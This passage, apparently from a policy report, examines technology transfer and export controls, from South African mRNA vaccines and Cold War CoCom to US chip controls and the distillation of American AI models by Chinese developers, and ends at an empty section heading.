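During the Covid-19 pandemic, a programme in South Africa tried to reproduce messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines without help from the companies that had developed them. These vaccines were a new kind, and the most effective against Covid-19. The mRNA molecule carries instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus, which prepares the immune system for the real one. In June 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) chose a group of South African institutions to learn to make mRNA vaccines and teach others. Moderna and Pfizer, the main American producers, declined to share their know-how.

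A Cape Town company, Afrigen, set out to copy Moderna's vaccine from public information. Scientists at Stanford University had worked out the vaccine's genetic sequence from leftover doses and posted it online, and patents and journal articles described much of the chemistry. Moderna had also promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic. Working with the University of the Witwatersrand, Afrigen made its first laboratory batches by early February 2022, a few months after it started.

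Going from a laboratory batch to a licensed product took much longer. Published sources don't explain how to keep quality consistent when producing large volumes, especially when wrapping the fragile mRNA in tiny droplets of fat. Afrigen had to work this out by experiment, find suppliers for specialised ingredients, and build a plant that met medical standards. It also lacked Moderna's clinical data, so it would need its own trials. WHO expected approval in 2024 at the earliest, and its director-general argued that help from the original makers would save at least a year. The first human trials, planned for late 2022, were delayed, and demand for Covid vaccines fell in the meantime.

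The programme did not produce a vaccine in time for the pandemic, but it gave Afrigen a working process, which the company has been teaching to manufacturers in other developing countries and adapting to diseases such as tuberculosis. Pfizer's more conventional agreement with Biovac, another Cape Town company, was signed in the same year and would have transferred less knowledge, because it covered only the last stage of production, putting finished vaccine into vials.

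### The European Union's plan

The European Union now wants to impose on Chinese companies some of the conditions that China imposed on European ones. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act, which would apply to foreign investments of more than 100 million euros in batteries, electric vehicles, solar panels and critical raw materials, according to the law firm Dechert's *The Industrial Accelerator Act* (2026). It would cover only investors from countries with more than 40 per cent of the world's manufacturing capacity in the sector, which in practice mostly means China. The South China Morning Post noted that the conditions mirror those that Beijing used for decades.

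According to the law firm McDermott, an investor would have to meet at least four of six conditions. Two concern ownership: a 49 per cent limit on the foreign share, and a joint venture in which European partners take part in management and technology transfer. Mondaq's *EU Industrial Accelerator Act introduces new conditions for strategic foreign investments* lists the other four: licensing technology to the European business, spending at least 1 per cent of that business's yearly revenue on research in the EU, meeting a rule on the make-up of the workforce, and planning to buy more from European suppliers. A Chinese battery maker could therefore keep full ownership by meeting those four. That would bring the policy closer to Japan's licensing than to China's joint ventures, although none of the six conditions tests whether the local side has learned, as the railway ministry did.

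None of this was law in early December 2026. In July the member states' governments still disagreed about the foreign-investment powers (Kroet, 2026, *EU Industrial Accelerator Act work going in 'right direction,' governments say*). In September the members of the European Parliament leading work on the bill proposed tighter limits on Chinese investment than the Commission had (Euronews, 2026, *European Parliament's report tightens investment conditions in the EU*). Industry ministers debated the bill again on 3 December. Ireland, which is chairing the talks, has offered another compromise and wants the governments to agree by the end of the year (Májek, 2026, *Česko podpořilo otevřenější pravidla pro evropský průmysl*). Much of the governments' disagreement is about which friendly countries' products should count as European. Parliament was also aiming to vote in December, after which Parliament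 and the governments would have to agree on one text. The Chinese business chamber in the EU, which represents more than 1,000 companies, has warned of "counterproductive effects" (Global Times, 2026, *EU's Industrial Accelerator Act risks 'counterproductive effects'*).

Europe has a large market, and China's battery makers compete fiercely for customers. But the European companies that would receive the technology look weaker, since Northvolt, the Swedish company that was Europe's main hope in batteries, went bankrupt in 2025. Chinese companies may also need their government's permission to transfer the technology the EU asks for, because in July 2025 China restricted exports of some of its technology for making battery materials. Japan and South Korea seldom faced this obstacle, because the United States mostly left its companies free to license technology to these two allies.

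## What happened when governments withheld technology?

While the United States let its companies license technology to Japan and South Korea, it tried to keep much of the same technology from the Soviet Union. Its main tool was the export control, a government rule that bans the sale or sharing of a technology abroad or requires a license for it. The share of American exports subject to such rules doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper.

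### Other suppliers and home-made substitutes

Whether a control works depends, as Alfaro and colleagues argue, on the number of other suppliers and on the target's ability to develop a substitute. Both can be put in years. If another supplier would begin selling to the target after B years, and the target could make an adequate substitute after M years, then in the simplest case

delay = the smaller of B and M

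Suppose a country stops selling a machine tool that the target country would need eight years to copy. If a foreign competitor starts selling a similar tool after two years, the delay is two years. If nobody else makes the tool, the delay is eight years. Smuggling shortens the time it takes to get the tool from abroad. A substitute may be adequate but worse and more expensive, so a control can keep hurting the target after the delay is over.

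Sorting both quantities into high and low gives four cases.

| | Target can't soon build a substitute | Target can build a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Few alternative suppliers | Western computers and machine tools for the Soviet bloc (1949–94); American research partners for blacklisted Chinese firms (2013–19) | British textile machines (until 1843) and British yarn in Napoleon's empire; goods under a US rule on China (2007); Chinese rare earths (2010) |
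| Many alternative suppliers | Spyware (since 2013); chipmaking equipment for China (2020–23) | Commercial satellites (1999–2014); American supplies for blacklisted Chinese firms |

Several of these placements are arguable, and a case can change rows when a new competitor appears or an ally stops enforcing the rules.

### Britain's artisans and machines

In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit British artisans for work abroad. Artisans who ignored an order to come home could lose their property and their rights as subjects. Between 1750 and 1786 Parliament banned the export of most textile machinery and many metalworking tools. It lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

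For much of this time Britain was the only country with working cotton-spinning factories, so buyers had no other supplier. But they could build the machines themselves once someone showed them how. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered mill at Cromford in 1771, and by 1784 a German merchant had a copy running near Düsseldorf, with help from a worker who knew the original. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in an English mill, sailed for America without telling the authorities his occupation. The Rhode Island merchants who hired him already owned spinning machines but lacked the tacit knowledge to get them working. By the end of 1790 Slater had rebuilt the machines and was spinning cotton.

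Mechanised spinning therefore took 13 to 19 years to reach these two places. It is unclear how much of that delay the laws caused, since skilled mechanics were scarce and would have been slow to move anyway. The laws also did not stop emigrants from becoming suppliers. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's firm later sold machinery across Europe. British machine makers eventually complained that the ban mainly protected their foreign competitors.

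In France, a captive market helped mechanised cotton spinning grow. From 1806 Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of the continent. Smugglers still brought them in, but by longer routes, and the cost of getting British yarn rose much more in some French regions than in others. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) compares these regions, since the differences in protection had little to do with how promising each region was for cotton. The better-protected regions added more mechanised spinning capacity and still had more long after the blockade ended. Their industrial output per head was also higher until the second half of the nineteenth century, though not later. According to Juhász's 2014 draft, France and Belgium still had larger cotton-spinning industries in 1850 than continental countries that had not been shielded from British trade.

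Napoleon kept out yarn and cloth, but the know-how had largely arrived already. The result therefore supports the idea that local producers grow when foreign competition disappears, provided they have the technique. Growth did not make French spinning mills more productive right away, because they had to work out by trial and error how to organise a factory (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, 2024).

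### CoCom and the propeller machines

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from communist countries. Japan joined in 1952. The committee kept common lists of controlled weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods, and members had to agree unanimously to change them. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone, so enforcement was up to each member. It closed in 1994.

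CoCom's members made nearly all the world's advanced computers and chips, and the Soviet Union found these very hard to reproduce. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, using documents and machines that its agents and front companies had obtained. The first copies appeared in about 1972, eight years after IBM announced the originals. Soviet computing stayed behind until the country collapsed. CoCom was only partly responsible, because the planned economy gave factories little reason to make reliable parts, and copying kept good engineers working on old designs. The policy was also expensive for CoCom's members. A panel of the US National Academies estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985.

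The best-known leak involved companies from two members of the alliance. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard after telling the Japanese authorities that they were simpler models. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The machines could shape ship propellers very precisely, which makes submarines quieter and harder to find. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, and it became public in 1987. Congress banned both companies from the American market for several years.

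CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies European security, says that the machines allowed the Soviet Union to make quieter propellers. They probably helped, but Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. CEPA also blames the tighter American controls that followed for driving American toolmakers out of business, but the controls are unlikely to be the main cause, because Japanese competitors had been taking those companies' customers since the late 1970s. The case does show that two companies can undo a joint control even when dozens of others, in many countries, obey it.

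### When other sellers step in

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed seconds after launch. American engineers helped to investigate that failure and an earlier one, and a congressional inquiry concluded that they had given China knowledge that could improve its missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites to the list of weapons, which had much stricter export licensing, from March 1999.

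European companies could build satellites too. One of them, which became Thales Alenia Space, developed a model advertised as free of controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in 2007. Meanwhile, China was building its own communications satellites and sold one to Nigeria. By industry counts, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from around three-quarters before the change to half or less a few years later.

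It is still disputed how much of this fall the rules caused. The telecoms boom ended in 2001, and only a couple of dozen large satellites were ordered worldwide each year, so a few contracts could change market shares a lot. American space companies surveyed for a 2014 Commerce Department report estimated that export controls had lost them roughly 1 to 2 billion dollars in sales between 2009 and 2012. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the fall in market share would suggest, and the estimate comes from companies with an interest in looser rules. Most commercial satellites returned to ordinary licensing in 2014.

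A buyer that can't make a technology may still get around export controls if enough sellers offer it. Dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control exports of spyware, software that secretly monitors phones and computers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that vendors set up subsidiaries in other countries to evade the rules. The Israeli company QuaDream used one to reach the European market.

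Something similar happened with chipmaking equipment. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, studied American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment between 2020 and 2023 by comparing exports of the controlled products to China with exports of other products and to other destinations. Other countries' exports of equipment to China rose by 66.2 per cent on average, and the European Union's more than doubled. Some of the buying was probably stockpiling by Chinese firms that expected Japan and the Netherlands to impose controls too, as both did in 2023. CNAS warned in 2020 that there were fewer and fewer opportunities for effective controls because know-how had spread to so many countries.

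### China's response to the rule of 2007

In June 2007 the US government began to require licences for dozens of civilian products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were going to the Chinese military. A 2006 draft of the list covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review, partly because they had less military use and partly because China could buy them elsewhere. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products on the final list with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after 2007. It also compares firms within the same county and year, which removes the effect of local subsidies and targets that applied to every firm there.

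The rule had a large effect on trade. Affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the other firms', and their imports of them from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent. Other foreign suppliers therefore made up only part of the loss. Affected firms then did more research than the others:

| Outcome at affected firms | Change relative to the comparison firms |
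|---|---|
| Research spending | +49.1 per cent |
| Patent applications | +41.3 per cent |
| Patents related to the controlled goods | +65.1 per cent |
| Inventors named on patents | +30.4 per cent |

Private firms accounted for most of the response. The gains lasted until at least 2013, when the data end, and the number of patents later granted also rose, so the extra applications weren't all worthless. Chinese companies that made the controlled products and sold them to affected firms increased their related patents by 361 per cent. Because they started from almost nothing, this amounts to about one extra patent a year for every 14 suppliers.

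The comparison is imperfect because officials had dropped goods that were easier to buy elsewhere, so the two groups of importers weren't quite alike. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on size, growth and past research, the increase in patents held up but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. In another check, on a much smaller sample, only some of the gains remained significant. It seems fairly safe to conclude that Chinese firms did more inventive work, but the exact percentages are much less certain. Losing imports also hurt the affected firms, whose sales fell by 3.4 per cent and capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the others.

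### Blacklisted companies and their suppliers

Since 1997 the US Commerce Department has also kept an Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence, which the department usually refuses. It added Huawei in 2019. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) traced what happened to 156 American companies when the department put their Chinese customers on this list or one of two related lists.

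In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 per cent relative to what the market would have predicted. The loss averaged 857 million dollars per company and totalled about 130 billion. Their revenue later fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared the goods would be passed on. In the next three years they found no more new customers at home or in allied countries than similar companies did.

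The Chinese customers adapted faster. They signed up new Chinese suppliers and ended with about as many suppliers as before, while their existing foreign suppliers outside the United States sold more. But the number of suppliers doesn't show whether the new parts were as good as the old ones. Some Chinese companies also moved production abroad. Liu and Lu (2026), in *How Export Controls Reshape China's Outward FDI*, found that the value of Chinese investment abroad more than doubled in the industries that controls had hit, so third countries can gain factories from a dispute between two others.

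Losing sales can also slow a company's learning. In many industries unit costs fall as total output builds up, which economists call learning by doing. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in chipmaking. Suppose a chipmaker's unit cost falls by 20 per cent each time its total output doubles. If its output grows from 100,000 chips to 400,000, its unit cost will fall by 36 per cent. If an export control takes away some of its customers and it reaches only 300,000, the cost will fall by about 30 per cent, leaving each chip about a tenth more expensive to make than it would have been. A competitor that takes over those customers gains the experience instead. Hyungjin Kim's 2025 working paper on the AI-chip industry, which Alfaro and colleagues review, concludes that losing this experience may cause American firms to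 fall behind competitors that can still sell to the closed market.

In *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defenders of controls argue that American companies' position relative to foreign ones matters more than lost sales, and that effective controls must block other countries' sales too. This is a fair objection, but Crosignani and colleagues found that other countries' companies did sell more, so the controls they studied often didn't meet this standard either. Lost sales also don't always stop companies from investing. According to CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, companies hit by the October 2022 chip controls increased their research spending and patenting more than comparable companies, perhaps because demand for AI chips was growing so fast.

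*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms blacklisted between 2013 and 2019 with other firms that had similar patent records. The blacklisted firms' patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent, or 14 per cent after adjusting for quality. Most of the fall came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States, and those firms also collaborated less with Americans afterwards. Firms with no such history applied for more patents, if anything. Applications fell less among the most inventive tenth of firms in each industry, and among firms in fields where China was already close to the United States technologically.

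The two policies restricted different things, which is why this result looks like the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. The 2007 rule cut off goods, and importers could assign more of their own engineers to replacing them. Listing a company also cut it off from American co-inventors, whom Chinese firms could not easily replace. American firms that had worked with Chinese inventors also patented less after the United States sanctioned firms in their field.

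### Do controls backfire?

Results like those from 2007 have encouraged the view that controls are self-defeating. In comments on AI chip restrictions published by the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, which polls economists from many universities, one economist predicts that China will "pay a steep cost in the short run" and gain a strategic asset later. Another recalls Mancur Olson's argument that withholding a "strategic" good seldom achieves much, because there is usually another way to meet the same need.

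More research and more patents show that the target is trying harder. They don't show that it caught up sooner than it would have with open trade, because it has also lost what it was learning from foreign goods and partners. Suppose that a firm's yearly progress is the sum of what its own research adds and what its imports add, and apply the changes that Liu and colleagues measured, a 49.1 per cent rise in research and a 55.4 per cent fall in imports:

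| | Imports teach a lot | Imports teach little |
|---|---|---|
| Progress a year before the control | 10 from research + 12 from imports = 22 | 10 from research + 5 from imports = 15 |
| Progress a year after the control | 14.9 + 5.4 = 20.3 | 14.9 + 2.2 = 17.1 |

The starting values are invented. With these percentages, the control speeds up the firm's progress only if imports had been adding less than about 0.89 times as much to it as the firm's own research. Even this calculation favors the view that controls backfire, because it assumes that 50% more research produces 50% more progress, which rarely happens. Patents are also an imperfect measure of progress. Alfaro and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese government targets led firms to rush out patent applications at the end of the year, which lowered their quality. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra effort led to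 lasting improvements in technology.

China's restrictions on rare earth exports show the effects of withholding over a longer period. These metals go into magnets, lasers and many electronic parts, and China mined about 95 per cent of the world's supply when it cut its export quotas by about 40 per cent in 2010. Alfaro, Fadinger and two co-authors found in a 2025 study that innovation rose worldwide in industries that used rare earths heavily, much of it aimed at using less of them. Mines opened or reopened in Australia and California. Then prices collapsed, China dropped its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and the owner of the Californian mine went bankrupt the same year. Other countries still depended on China when it restricted exports again in 2025, and foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets.

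The Soviet Union also worked hard to replace what CoCom denied it, but it stayed behind. Britain's customers caught up, but they might have done so faster if they could have bought the machines and hired the mechanics openly. None of these cases shows what would have happened if trade had stayed open, and Alfaro and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established how large the target's response is compared with the harm the control does.

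### What is delay worth?

If a control will probably not stop a determined country for good, its value depends on what a few years are worth. That depends partly on how fast the technology is improving. If performance doubles every T years, a country that is D years late is behind by a factor of

2^(D/T)

A two-year delay leaves a country about 7 per cent behind in a technology whose performance doubles every twenty years, and a factor of four behind in one that doubles every year. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for much of the Cold War, so an eight-year lag like that of the copied IBM computers would mean a sixteenfold gap in transistor count.

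But fast progress doesn't make every delay more valuable. The factor measures how far a country is behind the leader, which matters when two sides compete directly, as with radar and the aircraft trying to evade it. If the worry is that a country will reach a fixed level of ability, such as designing a particular weapon, a two-year delay postpones that by two years at any rate of progress. Controls also have to be updated as the technology improves. CoCom limited computer exports by processing speed, and ordinary office machines kept exceeding the limits, so officials had to either revise the lists or police goods that anyone could buy in a shop.

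To widen the lead, a control must also slow the target more than it slows the country that imposes it. If the target loses two years and the leader's own companies lose half a year of progress because they have fewer customers to learn from, the lead grows by a year and a half. If a foreign competitor starts supplying the target after six months, the lead may not grow at all. Even a successful delay reduces the leader's influence over the target. Becko and O'Connor (2025), whose model Alfaro and colleagues discuss, show that a country expecting a future conflict may do better to encourage trade in peacetime, so that the other side still depends on it when the conflict comes.

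## How does frontier AI differ from earlier transferred technologies?

Most of the evidence on technology transfer comes from factories, and the export controls described so far mainly covered machines, parts and the people who could work them. A trained AI model is a file that anyone with its weights can copy in hours, whereas a carmaker needs years to build a second plant. But making the next model takes scarce chips and experienced researchers, and in that respect AI is more like chipmaking than ordinary software.

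The table compares four things that a country might obtain. The entries are broad judgements.

| | Car plant | Leading-edge chip factory | Open model weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is codified | Drawings, machines, quality manuals | Chip designs, equipment, process recipes | The whole trained model | Only the answers |
| What stays tacit | Running the line, managing suppliers | Getting most of the chips to work | How to train a successor | Nearly everything |
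| Cost of one more copy | High | Very high | Almost nothing, plus chips to run it | Computing for each answer |
| Number of suppliers | Many | Very few | Several | Three at the very top |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | Only its designs, managers and orders | Spare parts and servicing | No | Yes, at once |
| How soon it is outdated | Years to decades | A few years at the leading edge | Months | Months, but the developer replaces it |

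A carmaker can ship drawings and machines, but the buyer still has to learn to use them. Hyundai went through a dozen failed prototypes before its own engine worked. Chipmaking takes even more experience. Two factories with the same machines can produce very different shares of working chips until their engineers have adjusted hundreds of steps. A frontier AI model's weights are unusual because they already contain the model's abilities. Whoever runs the model gets the answers the developer would get without knowing how training produced them, and needs that knowledge only to build a successor.

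AI differs most from factories in how much a copy costs. At one byte each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is much more expensive because the parameters have to sit in the chips' fast memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so running one copy takes about twenty of these chips. With hosted access, the developer buys the chips and charges for the model's answers.

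Many companies can build a car plant, but only a handful make leading-edge chips, and they all depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns. Several companies publish the weights of strong models, but the best models are available only as hosted services. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held nearly all of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, in early December 2026. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The index had switched to harder tests in October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old ones.

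A foreign owner can't take a car plant home, but it can stop sending designs, managers and orders. Productivity fell at the Indonesian factories that lost their foreign owners. A chip factory needs its equipment makers for servicing. Nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded, though a developer can decide not to publish the next set. A hosted model can become unavailable overnight, as Anthropic's did in June 2026.

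Models also become outdated much faster than factories. The best score on an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the think tank SCSP, gives scores on that index of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that gap is about four months of progress.

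### Are substitutes for frontier AI plentiful?

Alfaro and colleagues expect some denied technologies to be far easier to replace than others. They put it in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch. If the price of one input rises by a factor p relative to an alternative, buyers' use of the alternative relative to the original rises by a factor of

p^σ

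An export control acts like a very large price increase, and its effect depends partly on how easily users can switch to an alternative, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of a technology doubles, use of the alternative relative to it rises by only 7 per cent when σ is 0.1, but eightfold when σ is 3. Alfaro and colleagues think σ is near zero for the most advanced chipmaking equipment but potentially high for AI, because so much AI knowledge is available as open weights, training algorithms and published research. They add that nobody has yet estimated these values.

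Some evidence supports their view of AI. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. American companies also use foreign substitutes. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

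The main reply is that a downloaded model can replace another model, but not the means of making one. The most obvious shortage is compute. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs 38 billion dollars to build and 0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its chips come from the factories whose equipment has almost no substitutes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China is also more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply chain (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

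Experienced researchers are scarce as well. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The essay also notes that Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed the transformer (the design behind today's language models), the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models. Scarcity can also encourage invention, and Alfaro and colleagues think American chip controls may be speeding up Chinese work on efficient algorithms. That would not mean that companies with few chips will out-invent companies with many.

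Even published training methods depend partly on tacit knowledge. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (Lambert, 2026) describes how two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled to update their methods and to use the strongest models as teachers, although both publish their data and recipes. A smaller, unexpected model is often a better teacher, and developers can only find out which one by trying.

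Alfaro and colleagues are probably right about a government that wants a good model for its hospitals or ministries, since it can choose among several. Their argument is less convincing for a country that wants to build the next frontier model, because it needs chips, and the machines that make chips have almost no substitutes (σ is near zero).

### Learning from a model's answers

A developer can make a substitute for a strong model through distillation, which involves giving the model a large set of tasks, collecting its answers and training a weaker model to produce similar ones. The Google researchers who named the technique in 2015 used the term more narrowly, for training the weaker model to match the probabilities that the stronger one assigns to every possible answer. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests "synthetic data" as a better name for what companies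 do now.

A model's ordinary output can be used to train another model, and factories have no real counterpart to this. Soviet engineers took years to copy IBM's computers by studying the machines and their documents. A company that learns from a model's output doesn't need a local plant, a shared supplier or a former employee of the model's developer. It pays the usual price for the answers but nothing for what its own model learns from them, so the gain is a spillover. Foreign carmakers could teach their suppliers while keeping secrets from their competitors. This is harder for an AI developer because a competitor can be one of its customers.

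Developers usually forbid such use by competitors. During 2026 Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, according to SCSP:

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

These are Anthropic's own allegations, and they cover different periods. In September a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, accusing the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. That month China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities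 over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They say it makes development faster and cheaper, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars leaves out the data it obtained this way. Some of their details are doubtful. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had used by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect.

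Lambert, who has worked on open models, accepts that distillation helps, above all when a model enters a field where American companies are far ahead, such as research-level physics, because the stronger model's answers provide examples of good reasoning in that field. The developer then has to produce and filter many more examples and put the model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training rewards success. Since reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance, Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time.

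Lambert estimates that a typical set of examples for the first stage has around a million prompts. By that rough measure, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would be a small part of one set, while Alibaba's 28.8 million could fill many. A single programming task can take dozens of exchanges, though, so the number of examples may be smaller than the number of exchanges.

Other writers also doubt that distillation is central to Chinese progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes it as an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but not the main source of that progress. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies, because large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. However, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese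 models behind" is the wrong question*, consider its influence plausibly significant. They list it with smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers as ways Chinese models draw on American work, and think it is among the easier ones to stop.

Nobody has measured the effect of distillation the way Bai and colleagues measured technology transfer in cars, by comparing companies that had access with companies that did not. SCSP warns that benchmark scores don't show how much of China's progress is its own and how much comes from distillation. By its reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. The gap widened during the alleged distillation campaigns, so distillation was not enough to keep Chinese companies level. It probably saves them time and money,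 and the companies with the best engineers probably gain the most.

### How long does a handicap last?

Because AI gets cheaper so quickly, a country that pays more than others for a given result can catch up with today's prices soon. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025 it cost 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. On average, costs fell about 13-fold a year. If a country's costs are h times higher than everyone else's, and costs fall g-fold each year, the delay in months is

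12 × ln h ÷ ln g

With h at 10 and g at 13, the delay is 12 × 2.30 ÷ 2.56, or about eleven months. A country that pays ten times as much can afford by then what others can afford now. The delay depends a lot on g, which is highest just after someone first reaches a given level of performance.

| Yearly fall in cost | What it describes | Delay from a tenfold handicap |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | A newly reached level of performance | 6 months |
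| 13-fold | The average | 11 months |
| 4.7-fold | The same level two years later | 18 months |
| 3-fold | Better algorithms alone | 25 months |

Eleven months underestimates the delay for a country that can't buy new chips. The 13-fold average partly reflects better hardware, which such a country doesn't get, and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tries to remove both effects and estimates that better algorithms alone cut costs about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar figures, including a guess of fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At threefold a year, the delay is more than two years.

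The excluded country's cost disadvantage also grows over time. If everyone else's costs fell 13-fold in a year and its own fell threefold, its costs would go from 10 to 43 times theirs. That is probably too pessimistic, since some of the 13-fold fall comes from sellers cutting their margins, and the country may have improving chips of its own. But new hardware is especially important for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. And a low price per answer doesn't help a country that has too few chips to serve its users.

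Even 25 months is short compared with the ten years or more that Chinese carmakers took to learn from their joint ventures. In December 2016, researchers had not yet published the transformer. An AI partnership that taught at the pace of those car ventures would pass on methods that frontier developers had abandoned, although skills such as running a large data centre or cleaning data would stay useful for longer.

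### Which earlier findings carry over?

We can infer that an earlier finding should apply to AI if whatever caused it is still present. The safest inference concerns absorptive capacity, since everyone can download open weights and read the published papers, yet American and Chinese companies still make virtually all of the top-ranked models. The rule that a control lasts until another supplier or a substitute appears should also carry over strongly, which implies a long delay for chipmaking machines and a short one for model weights. The difference between using a technology and being able to produce it should carry over too, as should the finding that losses follow when a foreign owner leaves. Withdrawing a hosted model can cause such losses in a day. The test for an enclave applies to data centres with little change, because they hire staff and buy supplies like any other plant.

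Findings about local suppliers apply only weakly to frontier AI. Costa Rican firms improved by selling to multinationals, but a hosted model needs no local suppliers, and most of the money spent on a data centre goes to chips that few countries make. Joint-venture requirements should also be less effective. Volkswagen had to build cars in China to avoid the tariff, whereas an AI developer can serve a country from abroad, so the government has less to offer in return for knowledge. Governments keep some bargaining power where they can block the service or where the company needs local premises, as foreign cloud providers do in China. Chinese firms did more research after the 2007 American export rule, and the incentive to replace missing imports is just as strong in AI, but advanced chips are much harder to replace than most of the goods that rule covered.

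The effect sizes and learning times measured for earlier technologies don't carry over to frontier AI. There is no reason to expect partners to get 8.3 per cent of their improvement from a foreign AI company, suppliers to become 4 to 9 per cent more productive, or learning to take ten years. Researchers also can't assume, as most of the earlier studies did, that a foreign firm's knowledge spreads only where the firm buys, hires or competes. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but it still reports millions of exchanges with Chinese companies.

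## What have controls on AI chips done to Chinese AI?

Chinese developers can learn from an American model over the internet, but they need chips to train and run models of their own. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and of the machines that make them. The controls have held back China's chip industry and left the country with far less compute than the United States. They have had less effect on Chinese models, the best of which are only months behind the best American ones.

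### What the controls cover

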